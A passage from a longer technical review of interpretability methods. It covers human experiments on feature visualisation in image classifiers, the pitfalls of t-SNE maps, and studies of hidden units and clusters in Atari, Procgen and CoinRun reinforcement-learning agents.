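In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how useful optimised images are by testing whether they help people predict a unit's activity. Participants saw reference images that excite an InceptionV1 channel strongly and others that excite it very little. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they expected to excite the channel more. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

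The researchers included top examples as a baseline and expected optimised images to beat it. In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with top examples. They were also more confident with top examples, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%. When people saw just one strongly exciting image, accuracy was about 64% with optimised images and 73% with top examples.

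Participants' experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or for their reputation as easy to interpret, which answers the suspicion that published pictures are unusually good. Borowski and colleagues defend the comparison against the objection that real photographs have an unfair advantage as clues about other real photographs, arguing that people want to explain behaviour on real input.

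An accuracy of 82% doesn't contradict the theorem, because the way a person usually interprets these images can work for many of the units that training produces, with no guarantee that it will work for other units. The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range.

Optimised images should at least be better than top examples at separating the causes of a channel's activity from things that merely occur alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square reduced the channel's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants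 had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to wheels should choose the copy in which the wheels are visible.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the task themselves. Online participants were right 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no reference images. They scored 66 to 67% with top examples, with a mixture of both kinds, or with top examples blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Two crude strategies that use no reference images reached 63%: choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered, and choosing the copy whose square hides the least varied part of the photograph. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. A square of fixed size may cover only part of a cause, or cover other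 things along with it. Even so, optimised images gave no advantage over top examples, as they should have if they isolated causes much better.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1, an old network. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The study repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units, and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. With top examples, accuracy was around 80% for all the networks. Optimised images were less helpful than top examples for every network, and tended to be less helpful for networks that classified images more accurately.

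Zimmermann and colleagues also made this task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the photographs that people had to choose between from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of from the very end. Accuracy fell sharply with top examples and almost to chance with optimised images. The harder task would be unfair if units behaved differently at the very top of their range, so the researchers checked for a separate peak there and found that the distribution of activity tapered off smoothly. Units that people had understood well in the easy task were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one.

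### Making the images more natural

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use optimised images to explore a network, but not to confirm claims about it. If a unit's optimised image looks like a coin, that is a good reason to suspect that the unit detects coins, but confirming it requires other evidence. They also recommend viewing optimised images alongside the inputs that activate the unit most, and running their check on every new visualisation method.

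Several groups have tried to improve the optimised images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues noted that images optimised for a vision transformer contain much more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks and troughs fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases, which keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail natural without a separate penalty. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

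MACO's images looked more natural by every measure used. For one vision transformer, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 64 to 96% of MACO's images, compared with 25 to 61% for the method of *Feature Visualization*. In an experiment with 174 people, using covered-up photographs like those used in 2021, MACO's images helped participants significantly more than the older method's, which were not significantly better than no images.

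The experiment had no group that saw top examples, so it leaves open whether MACO beats them. It also tested only output units, whose meaning the class labels already supply, whereas people need help with hidden units. A natural-looking image also may not show what excites a unit most. When Fel and colleagues removed random cropping and noise from their method, the chosen unit's activity rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less natural. They warn that an image may have to look unnatural to show an accidental cue that a network relies on. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) continues in the same direction as MACO, guiding the search with statistics of the features that real images produce inside the network.

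### Sampling many images instead of finding one

All these repairs still look for a peak. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to explain a feature with a whole population of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the feature's activity on it. They look for a new distribution q in which the average activity reaches a chosen target, but which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. Minimising it subject to the target gives log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant, or

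q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

A higher target requires a larger β. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they concentrate on the images that activate the feature most.

One reason to sample is that the most probable point of a distribution can be unlike its typical members. For example, if each of the 12,288 numbers in a noise image is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but practically no draw will look like it. Optimised images can be untypical in a similar way. Bladon and Bent's image for the face area produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face.

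Zhou and colleagues argue that top examples are biased too. Many researchers select them by keeping only images on which the feature's activity exceeds some threshold. This can go wrong, for example, with a hypothetical feature whose activity is 0 on 90% of natural images, 1 on 9% and 3 on the remaining 1%.

| Activity | Natural images | Cut-off: above 0.9 | Cut-off: above 1 | q with β = 1 | q with β = 2 |
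|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 16% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 0% | 18% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 15% | 72% |

With the lower cut-off, nine out of ten selected images only just qualify, because strong responses are rare. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 1 replaces nearly the whole selection, so the feature may appear to mean something else. By contrast, the distribution q changes gradually with β. Taking the few highest images from a dataset avoids this bias, but it returns the same extreme cases every time, and the dataset may not contain the images that would show the feature best.

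How much this matters depends on how high the cut-off is. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, when the target activity was low, the share of selected points just above the threshold was 1.03% with a cut-off and 1.01% with their method. At the highest target, these shares were 1.86% and 0.83%. Their argument doesn't overturn the result of the human experiments, in which top examples, biased or not, helped people at least as much as optimised images did. But it helps to explain why both kinds of picture worked so badly for photographs a little below the top.

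Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and push each step towards higher activity. They tried this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly the images in sets of four shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave the new method 2.92 on average and MACO 1.92. But the raters didn't have to predict any activity, so a set could score well by suggesting a clear but wrong concept. The blind comparison also included no top examples.

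The diffusion model is a learned prior, so some details in the images may again come from the generator rather than the unit. Zhou and colleagues concede that their samples lean towards natural-looking images and can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. For a game-playing agent, the prior would have to describe game frames instead of photographs.

### Abstraction and the rest of the range

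Whether a unit is abstract depends on its whole range of responses, including where they stop. Suppose x in the earlier example measures how closely an object resembles an ordinary yellow coin. Unit B responds fully to an object halfway along the scale, and unit A doesn't respond to it. B is more tolerant, but it is more abstract only if the halfway object is something like a blue coin rather than a yellow crate, and the pictures of the two extremes don't show which it is.

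People seem unable to fill this gap by intuition, since optimised images hardly helped them in the harder 2023 task, even at the 99th percentile. The maze-playing agent described earlier suggests that the neglected part of the range may also be the part that matters in an agent, because later layers receive moderate as well as extreme activity. A better test would draw frames from every level of a unit's activity, including zero, and have someone predict each response from the supposed concept before measuring it.

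Sampling from q at several values of β would show more of the range than one optimised image does, but q(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero, however strongly the image would excite the unit. If every coin in the training frames is yellow and p describes those frames exactly, no value of β will produce a blue coin. Finding out whether the unit responds to blue coins therefore requires putting one in the game.

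## Two-dimensional maps of a game-playing agent's hidden activity

Researchers can study how an agent represents ordinary play by recording the activity of a whole hidden layer during a game, then mapping the frames so that those with similar activity lie close together. Unlike optimised images, these maps use real frames and give moderate activity as much weight as extreme activity. Some maps place frames close together even though they look different, which people took as evidence of abstraction.

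### How t-SNE draws the map

A layer of 512 units responds to a frame with 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. The usual tool for flattening such points is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It first turns distances into probabilities. For each frame i, it calculates how likely i would be to pick frame j as its neighbour if closer frames were likelier picks:

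p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)

d_ij is the distance between the layer's responses to frames i and j, the sum runs over all frames except i, and σ_i sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose the three other frames lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from frame i. With σ_i = 1, their probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005. With σ_i = 2, they are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08.

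The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the program finds the σ_i that gives this perplexity for each frame separately. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities (in bits) and roughly measures how many neighbours count. In the example it is 1.6 with the smaller σ_i and 2.5 with the larger.

The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of frames, which gives one probability p_ij per pair. On the map, the matching probability q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + m_ij²), where m_ij is the distance between the two dots. The dots start at random positions and move step by step to reduce

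Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij)

This cost is high when close neighbours end up far apart on the map, and low when distant frames end up close together. The map therefore mainly preserves which frames are near neighbours. It can't preserve all the larger distances. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat map. Because q_ij falls off slowly with distance, moderately different frames can move far apart on the map, which opens gaps between clusters.

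### Sizes, gaps and layouts

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped artificial data whose structure they knew. A cluster ten times as spread out as another looked about the same size, because t-SNE adapts each point's neighbourhood width, σ_i, to the local density of points. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, low perplexities made the clusters look equally spaced. At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points in 100 dimensions formed clumps that looked like real clusters. Some data also produced a different layout on each run. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters.

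*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a gap between two clusters can also mislead. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because every term in the formula for p(j|i) shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out. In the example above, adding 100 turns the squared distances 1, 4 and 16 into 101, 104 and 116. The distances are then about 10.0, 10.2 and 10.8, so the three frames are almost equally far away. A map with sharply separated clusters can therefore come from activity in which frames from the same cluster are hardly more alike than frames from different ones.

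Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by about 1%. Different changes produced completely different maps. However, earlier proofs guarantee that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear on the map. A cluster on the map is therefore a good reason to go back to the original 512 numbers and compare the distances within and between the groups.

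### The first map of an agent

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. It estimates the future reward from taking each action. The researchers let it play Space Invaders for two hours, mapped the activity of its last hidden layer with t-SNE and coloured each dot by the agent's value estimate.

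Frames that looked alike tended to lie close together, as did some frames that looked different but had similar expected rewards. Near the end of a level, for example, frames could be close together even if they differed in the orange bunkers that shelter the player. The bunkers matter little by then, so this fits the definition of abstraction. The researchers also mapped 30 minutes of human play together with the agent's own. The two sets of dots overlapped and had similar structure, which suggests that the representation also works for frames the agent didn't produce.

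Neighbouring dots with similar colours on the map are not evidence of learning. In a DQN, each value estimate is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activity plus a constant, so two frames that produce nearly the same activity must have nearly the same value estimates, even in a network with random weights. Neighbouring pairs of frames that look different are better evidence, but they are selected examples, and a few examples can't show how often the layer ignores irrelevant details.

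### Tunnels, oxygen and bonus bricks

*Graying the Black Box* examined DQN agents in much more detail, using the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, the researchers recorded the last hidden layer's 512 activations in 120,000 game states. They reduced each state's activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then used t-SNE to produce a two-dimensional map. They also wrote programs to extract game features from the screen, such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks or the submarine's oxygen level. Colouring the map by these features helped them describe each cluster, and clicking on a dot showed its frame and a saliency map. Arrows on a three-dimensional version showed how play moved from state to state.

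In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall and destroys many bricks. Three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging the tunnel, with the ball in different positions and moving in different directions. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel, then left through a single point on the map. Another group of clusters contained states from after the tunnel was finished, divided by whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

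The researchers called this hierarchical state aggregation. State aggregation is a form of state abstraction, and it is hierarchical here because large stages of play contain smaller groups. They also identified the digging stage as a skill, a stretch of behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping. In their view, the agent had found such abstractions by itself, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to design them by hand.

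The evidence from Seaquest is more mixed. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. Yet carrying a diver didn't raise the value estimate, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. A cluster of states with a diver on board is therefore poor evidence that the agent had learned what divers are for. The states at the end of a life split into three clusters based on graphics, according to whether the game drew the submarine in black and white, replaced it with drops or removed it. An abstract representation would be less likely to separate these states, since they mean the same thing for the player.

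In Pacman, each cluster had its own pattern of remaining bricks and part of the maze. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order and at very specific times, so the stage of the game, the time and the look of the screen changed together.

### A simplified game made of clusters

The claim about skills rested on people inspecting maps by eye. In a follow-up, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, acknowledged that it had no quantitative support, and they automated the analysis. The standard mathematical description of a game, a Markov decision process, lists its states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. Their semi-aggregated version replaces states with clusters and single actions with skills, each of which leads from one cluster to another. They built it as follows:

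1. Describe each game state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and the agent's value estimate.
2. Group the states into between 15 and 25 clusters, assigning each state to the cluster whose centre is closest to the state and its neighbours in time.
3. Count how often play moves from each cluster to each other cluster, how long this takes and how much reward it brings.
4. Repeat with different settings and choose a model that does well on four measures of fit.

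One measure compares each cluster's value in the simplified game with the agent's average value estimate for the states in that cluster. The error is the magnitude of the difference between these two vectors of values, divided by the magnitude of the agent's vector. Models do better on the other measures when clusters are compact, the agent stays within a cluster for longer and its moves between clusters are predictable. The two sets of values were very similar, and none of 10,000 models with randomly assembled clusters beat the chosen model on any measure.

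Random clusters are a weak baseline, however. With 20 equally large random clusters, play would move to a different cluster at about 95% of steps. Successive frames are nearly identical, so play would also change cluster far less often if the clusters were based on raw pixels or blocks of time within each game. The method also favours good scores because it uses the value estimate and nearness in time to form the clusters. Baram and colleagues concede that artefacts of the clustering method affect the skills they find.

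They also tested whether the model could predict bad games. They used earlier games to estimate how play moves between clusters in high-scoring and low-scoring games. They then watched 60 new games and stopped any that began to look more like the low-scoring ones. In Breakout, the games they didn't stop averaged 400 points, compared with 293 for all games. The averages rose by 20% in Seaquest and by 4.7% in Pacman. The agent played no better, but the test shows that the clusters contain information about a game's final score. That information could still come from simple visual cues, such as how many bricks remain.

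### Similar pixels, nearby moments and untrained networks

Each of these Atari games has a fixed scene, and Breakout's bricks only disappear until the wall is gone. States from the same stage therefore look alike and occur close together in time. A layer that only preserved the similarity of its inputs would produce clusters for the digging stage and for the play after it. Even the split by the ball's direction needs no abstraction, since a DQN receives several successive frames at once, which already show the direction.

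*Graying the Black Box* offers one cluster as evidence against this explanation. A bug sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these states formed their own cluster on the map, with high value estimates. The paper concludes that the representation reflects how the game works and not only its pixels. But a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, so the cluster fits both explanations.

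A map of the raw frames, made with the same settings, would show how much clustering the input already contains. The same map for an untrained network would show how much the architecture adds. Networks with random weights usually respond similarly to similar images, so their maps may also have clusters. Clusters are evidence of what the agent learned only if they appear after training and can't be explained by similar pixels or closeness in time. *Graying the Black Box* doesn't report a map of the raw frames or of an untrained network.

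The same researchers found a possible failure of abstraction in Breakout. The game's second screen is identical to the first except for the higher displayed score. An agent that ignored the score could play both screens the same way, but agents at the time scored around 450 of a possible 896 points, about the value of one screen. Saliency maps suggested that the score pixels affected the value estimate. The researchers proposed training an agent without those pixels to test this.

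### Clusters in levels that keep changing

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) object that because Atari scenes are fixed, one can't tell whether states are grouped by similar pixels or by similar meaning. They also criticise the hand-made features and the instability of t-SNE. They instead studied four games from the Procgen collection: CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. Their levels are procedurally generated, so the same situation can appear with different backgrounds and layouts.

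In one study, a small network was trained alongside the agent, rather than afterwards, to turn the agent's hidden activity into two coordinates. Like t-SNE, this network is designed to keep neighbouring points together. A second component places eight cluster centres on the map and assigns each frame to the nearest one. The policy receives the cluster's number as an extra input. Agents trained this way scored about as well as ordinary ones.

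Using half of the roughly 25,000 CoinRun frames, or a different random seed, changed the t-SNE map drastically but left the new map the same. Part of this stability is automatic because, once trained, the small network always gives the same activity the same coordinates. This stability doesn't show that a newly trained agent would form the same clusters.

In Ninja, the agent jumps between ledges towards a mushroom at the far right. One cluster contained frames in which it was about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained frames in which it approached the right edge. Fifteen people each judged clips from the clusters for two of three games. They rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5, including one that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill, and the average scores were between 4.10 and 4.50. They saw no clusters from raw pixels or an untrained network for comparison,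 and some of what they judged was descriptions that the researchers supplied.

Zhang and colleagues compared trained and untrained models on how often successive frames fall in different clusters and on how much the frames in a cluster differ, pixel by pixel, from the cluster's average image.

| Game | Changes of cluster, untrained | Changes of cluster, trained | Pixel distance, untrained | Pixel distance, trained |
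|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 28% | 11% | 77 | 100 |
| Jumper | 58% | 22% | 105 | 110 |
| Ninja | 27% | 27% | 88 | 142 |

If frames were assigned at random to eight equally large clusters, about 88% of pairs of successive frames would fall in different clusters. The rate for untrained networks was well below this, so they already group successive frames to some extent. In FruitBot and Jumper, training made the clusters more continuous in time and more varied in appearance, as expected if the agent had learned to group frames by situation. In Ninja, continuity hardly changed. The larger pixel distance there is ambiguous by itself, because badly mixed clusters would also contain very different images.

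An ordinary agent showed no clear clusters in this study, which is the biggest problem for the claim that agents form such clusters naturally. In its t-SNE map for CoinRun, the frames were scattered across the whole space. The agents with distinct clusters had trained with the extra components, which Zhang and colleagues say also make the clusters in the agent's own hidden activity denser. Training the same components with a reward unrelated to the game would help show how much of the grouping comes from learning to play.

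A description can fit nearly all the frames in a cluster without identifying what groups them. Jumper's screen has a radar that points to a carrot and a bar that shows its distance. When the researchers removed the carrot from one frame, it stayed in the cluster they had described as touching the carrot below, so the cluster apparently depends on the radar and the bar. In Ninja, an agent walked back and forth near a right-hand wall with no mushroom in sight, and its frames stayed in the cluster for approaching the mushroom.

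Zhang and colleagues report that the method works poorly for agents that play badly and that they had to choose the number of clusters themselves. A few of the eight clusters had two meanings.

### Clusters of combinations

Most of these studies concern abstraction, but one map is also relevant to compositionality. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams in randomly generated environments. A t-SNE map of one agent's internal states showed clusters that matched combinations of flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game.

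Such clusters show that the activity distinguishes the combinations, but a network can do this without any reusable parts. Take two features, holding a flag and being in one's own base, and two invented codes for them:

| Situation | Code with reusable parts | Code without reusable parts |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, away from base | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Flag, away from base | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
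| No flag, in base | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Flag, in base | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the first code, picking up a flag always adds (1, 0), wherever the agent is. The second code stores each combination separately. If the activity varies only slightly around these values, t-SNE can produce four clusters for either code. The first code's clusters might form a square, but distances between t-SNE clusters are too unreliable for a viewer to identify the code from that shape. Nested clusters don't distinguish the codes either, because any data with both large and small differences can produce them.

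A researcher can distinguish the two codes using the original activity. If the parts combine by addition, the activity for "flag, in base" should equal the activity for "flag, away" plus "no flag, in base" minus "no flag, away". In the first code, this calculation gives (1, 1), which matches the actual activity. In the second, it gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), but the actual activity is (0, 0, 0, 1). A researcher could also train a probe to detect whether the agent holds a flag, using only frames away from the base, and then test it on frames in the base.

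Jaderberg and colleagues trained probes for 200 yes-or-no features of the game. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91% on their agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by playing against itself (guessing would give 50%). They also found a neuron that was active exactly when a teammate held the flag. Early in training, this information was spread over many neurons. A neuron that responds to one feature regardless of the other features is better evidence of a reusable part than a cluster is, although it doesn't show how the agent combines that part with others.

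## Optimised images and top examples from Atari and CoinRun agents

A map of a whole layer can show that an agent groups certain frames together, but not what any single unit responds to. To find that out, several research teams have applied the methods developed for image classifiers to units in agents. Top examples were often interpretable, but optimised images were interpretable only occasionally, and those from the most thoroughly visualised agent looked like clouds of colour.

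### One network, seven ways of training it

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three runs for each. All the agents receive the four latest frames in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels, and process them with three convolutional layers and a dense layer. Of the five gradient-based algorithms, DQN and its descendants Rainbow and Ape-X learn the value of each action, while A2C and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The two evolutionary algorithms, ES and a genetic algorithm, try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

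The weights of the first layer connect directly to pixels, so a researcher can draw them as small images. In image classifiers, this layer nearly always includes crisp edge detectors. The gradient-trained agents sometimes had edge detectors too, but never ones as crisp, perhaps because Atari screens are visually simpler than photographs. The evolutionary agents' weights looked less regular, even when those agents played about as well as the others.

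An agent may not need learned visual features to play well. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the rest of the network. Of three Pong agents trained this way with the same settings, two reached expert scores of about 18 points out of a possible 21, and the third reached 14. Only 5 to 11 of the 64 units in their first dense layer were active, compared with 55 to 64 in agents with trained convolutional layers. Removing the active units reduced play to the level of random moves. Visualising the convolutional units would not show anything the agents had learned, because those layers were never trained.

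Such and colleagues did find one unit that seemed to detect a particular object. They made videos showing every unit's activity beside the game, and noticed that in an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest, the brightest unit in the third convolutional layer followed the player's submarine. The image patches that activated this unit most also showed submarines. The videos and patches both come from the agent's ordinary play, so they don't show whether the unit would respond to a submarine drawn differently, or to something else moving along the same path.

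The evolutionary agents had no such unit, and their activity seemed more spread out. But in Seaquest, all their runs settled on the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out. An agent that never surfaces has less need to track its submarine, so the difference may come from the strategy rather than how the agents learned.

Another unit, in the first layer of a Rainbow agent, responded to anything that blinks. This only requires comparing the brightness of a small patch across the four successive frames the unit receives. In Seaquest, both the oxygen meter and the submarine may flash when oxygen is low. Responding alike to these two different-looking signs of the same danger would fit the definition of abstraction, but the unit would probably respond to a harmless blinking object as well.

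### Partly readable images from Atari

An optimised image for an Atari agent is a stack of four frames. Such and colleagues made these images for DQN and Rainbow agents, starting from noise and shifting the frames by a few pixels during the search. For some units they penalised roughness or unnecessary bright pixels, and for the third convolutional layer in Seaquest they adjusted the penalties by hand to improve the images.

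In that layer, both agents' images seemed to contain particular styles of object and blinking. For one Rainbow unit, the optimised image included objects that blink between frames, and the top patches showed the submarine blinking shortly before it exploded, so the two methods agreed. For another, the top patches showed the submarine approaching the surface, which could not be inferred from the optimised image. In Pong, the images contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects, but Such and colleagues warn that these suggestive shapes need further checks.

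They also optimised images for output units in Seaquest. Rainbow's image seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed, whereas DQN's images were unreadable. This is weak evidence that Rainbow learned clearer features, because the two algorithms' output units measure different things. A DQN output is the expected future reward for one action. Rainbow estimates the probability of each of many possible amounts of reward, and the optimised unit gives the probability of a very low one. Its image therefore shows a bad situation, which may be easier to recognise than one with high expected reward. The comparison also used only one run of each algorithm.

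Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less success with the ordinary method. Even with all the usual penalties, their images looked nothing like valid game states. As a learned prior, they trained a second network on 10,000 frames of play to compress a frame into 100 numbers and rebuild it, then searched over those numbers instead of the pixels. Such networks tend to blur small objects, including ones essential to play, such as the ball in Pong, so the researchers gave more weight to errors in areas that affected the agent's choice. They also trained the second network to produce frames that the agent would respond to as it did to the originals.

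To check what the second network preserved, the researchers had agents play from the frames it rebuilt. The Pong agent scored 14 points with either the original or the rebuilt frames, but −8 with frames rebuilt by a standard version of the compressing network. In Q*bert, the average score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved version, so the rebuilt frames had lost something the agent needed.

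The images helped reveal a weakness in a Seaquest agent. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the agent valued a particular action highly, many of the results showed low oxygen, whichever action they chose. Only going up makes sense when oxygen is low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, which confirmed their suspicion. Because these images concern the agent's outputs, they provide little evidence about which features its hidden units use.

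### Clouds of colour from CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues had a better chance of finding general features, because their CoinRun agent kept encountering new levels. It failed to complete only about one in 200. Yet optimised images worked only for the agent's first layer, where they were comparable to an image classifier's. For deeper layers, the optimisation produced featureless clouds of colour.

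The researchers tried to improve the results in several ways, but none helped noticeably. They made the random shifts larger and smaller. Because the clouds tended towards pure colours such as red, cyan and white, they added a penalty that shrank the regions of pure colour but made the images no easier to read. They optimised for mixtures of channels instead of single ones, and tried an objective that exaggerates whatever the network detects in a reference image. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game whose characters and objects had randomly generated appearances, added noise to the frames, and briefly tried training on deliberately misleading images.

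They attribute this to CoinRun demanding little visual ability. The game has only a handful of objects, so an agent can recognise a coin by a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works on real frames but behaves unpredictably on the far larger set of images that the search can produce. It is plausible that a simple game demands little visual ability, since Norton's Pong agents played well with random filters.

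If monotonous visuals are the problem, training with varied colours and textures should produce better images. Hilton and colleagues' random objects did not, but an experiment with simulated robot arms had some success. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of arm to reach a red ball. For some agents, they changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step. These agents' optimised images looked more like edge detectors in the first layer, with higher contrast, and resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green in the second. Agents trained on unchanging visuals had simpler, more colourful images in both layers.

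A measurement of the weights across 40 agents supported the visual impression, as agents trained with random visuals had more spatial structure in their convolutional filters. If training keeps features that stay constant and matter for reward, we would expect the images to resemble the ball, as they do. But the ball was also the only object whose appearance never varied, so these images don't show that the agents learned a concept of "target" that would still apply if the ball changed colour.

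Dai and colleagues found the optimised images for value and action outputs largely uninterpretable. The optimised image for one first-layer filter was almost black, but switching that filter off cut the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%. An empty image or a cloud of colour therefore doesn't show that a unit is unimportant.

### Finding features in real frames

Top examples gave Hilton and colleagues much clearer results. Instead of looking at channels one at a time, they first searched for mixtures of channels that tend to be active together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. They sampled a few thousand frames and recorded the activity of all 32 channels at every position. Each position in each frame becomes one row of a large table M, and each channel one column. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to M:

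M ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a feature, described by how much of each channel it contains. Each row of W lists how much of every feature is present at one position in one frame. The user chooses the number of features. A made-up layer with three channels illustrates the calculation, with feature A = (2, 1, 0) and feature B = (0, 0, 3):

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of A | Amount of B |
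|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly hidden coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin and buzzsaw | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two features reproduce all four patches exactly. Because negative amounts are forbidden, features can only add to one another, which tends to make them easier to recognise. It also means that the method describes any layer as a sum of parts, even one that doesn't work that way, so a neat factorisation is not evidence of compositionality.

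In the CoinRun agent, the features were close to single channels, so the factorisation mainly selected channels rather than combining them. The researchers then displayed the patches that activated each feature most strongly and labelled 16 features of the third convolutional layer by hand. The labels included coins, buzzsaws, short and long walls, steps, the left and right ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes. Four labels join two things with "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one of these four ends in a question mark.

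One of the four, "agent or enemy moving right", is an odd abstraction because it combines the agent's own character, which is harmless, with enemies, which are fatal to touch. This does not necessarily cause problems, because the character always appears at the centre of the screen and the dense layers can treat a response there differently from the same response elsewhere.

### Dividing the value estimate among features

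Top examples show what activates a feature, but the agent may not use that feature. Hilton and colleagues estimated how much each feature matters by applying integrated gradients, an attribution method, to the hidden layer. They split the network into a first part, A, which turns a frame x into the layer's activity a = A(x), and a second part, F, which turns that activity into the value estimate V(x) = F(a).

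A simple attribution method would multiply each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the value estimate changes as that activation increases. This fails when the activation's effect has levelled off. For example, a coin detector might raise the value estimate by one point per unit of activity up to 1, but have no further effect above that. At an activity of 4, the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the value estimate to the detector, even though silencing it would lower the estimate by one point.

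Integrated gradients avoid this by raising all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and averaging the gradient along the way:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

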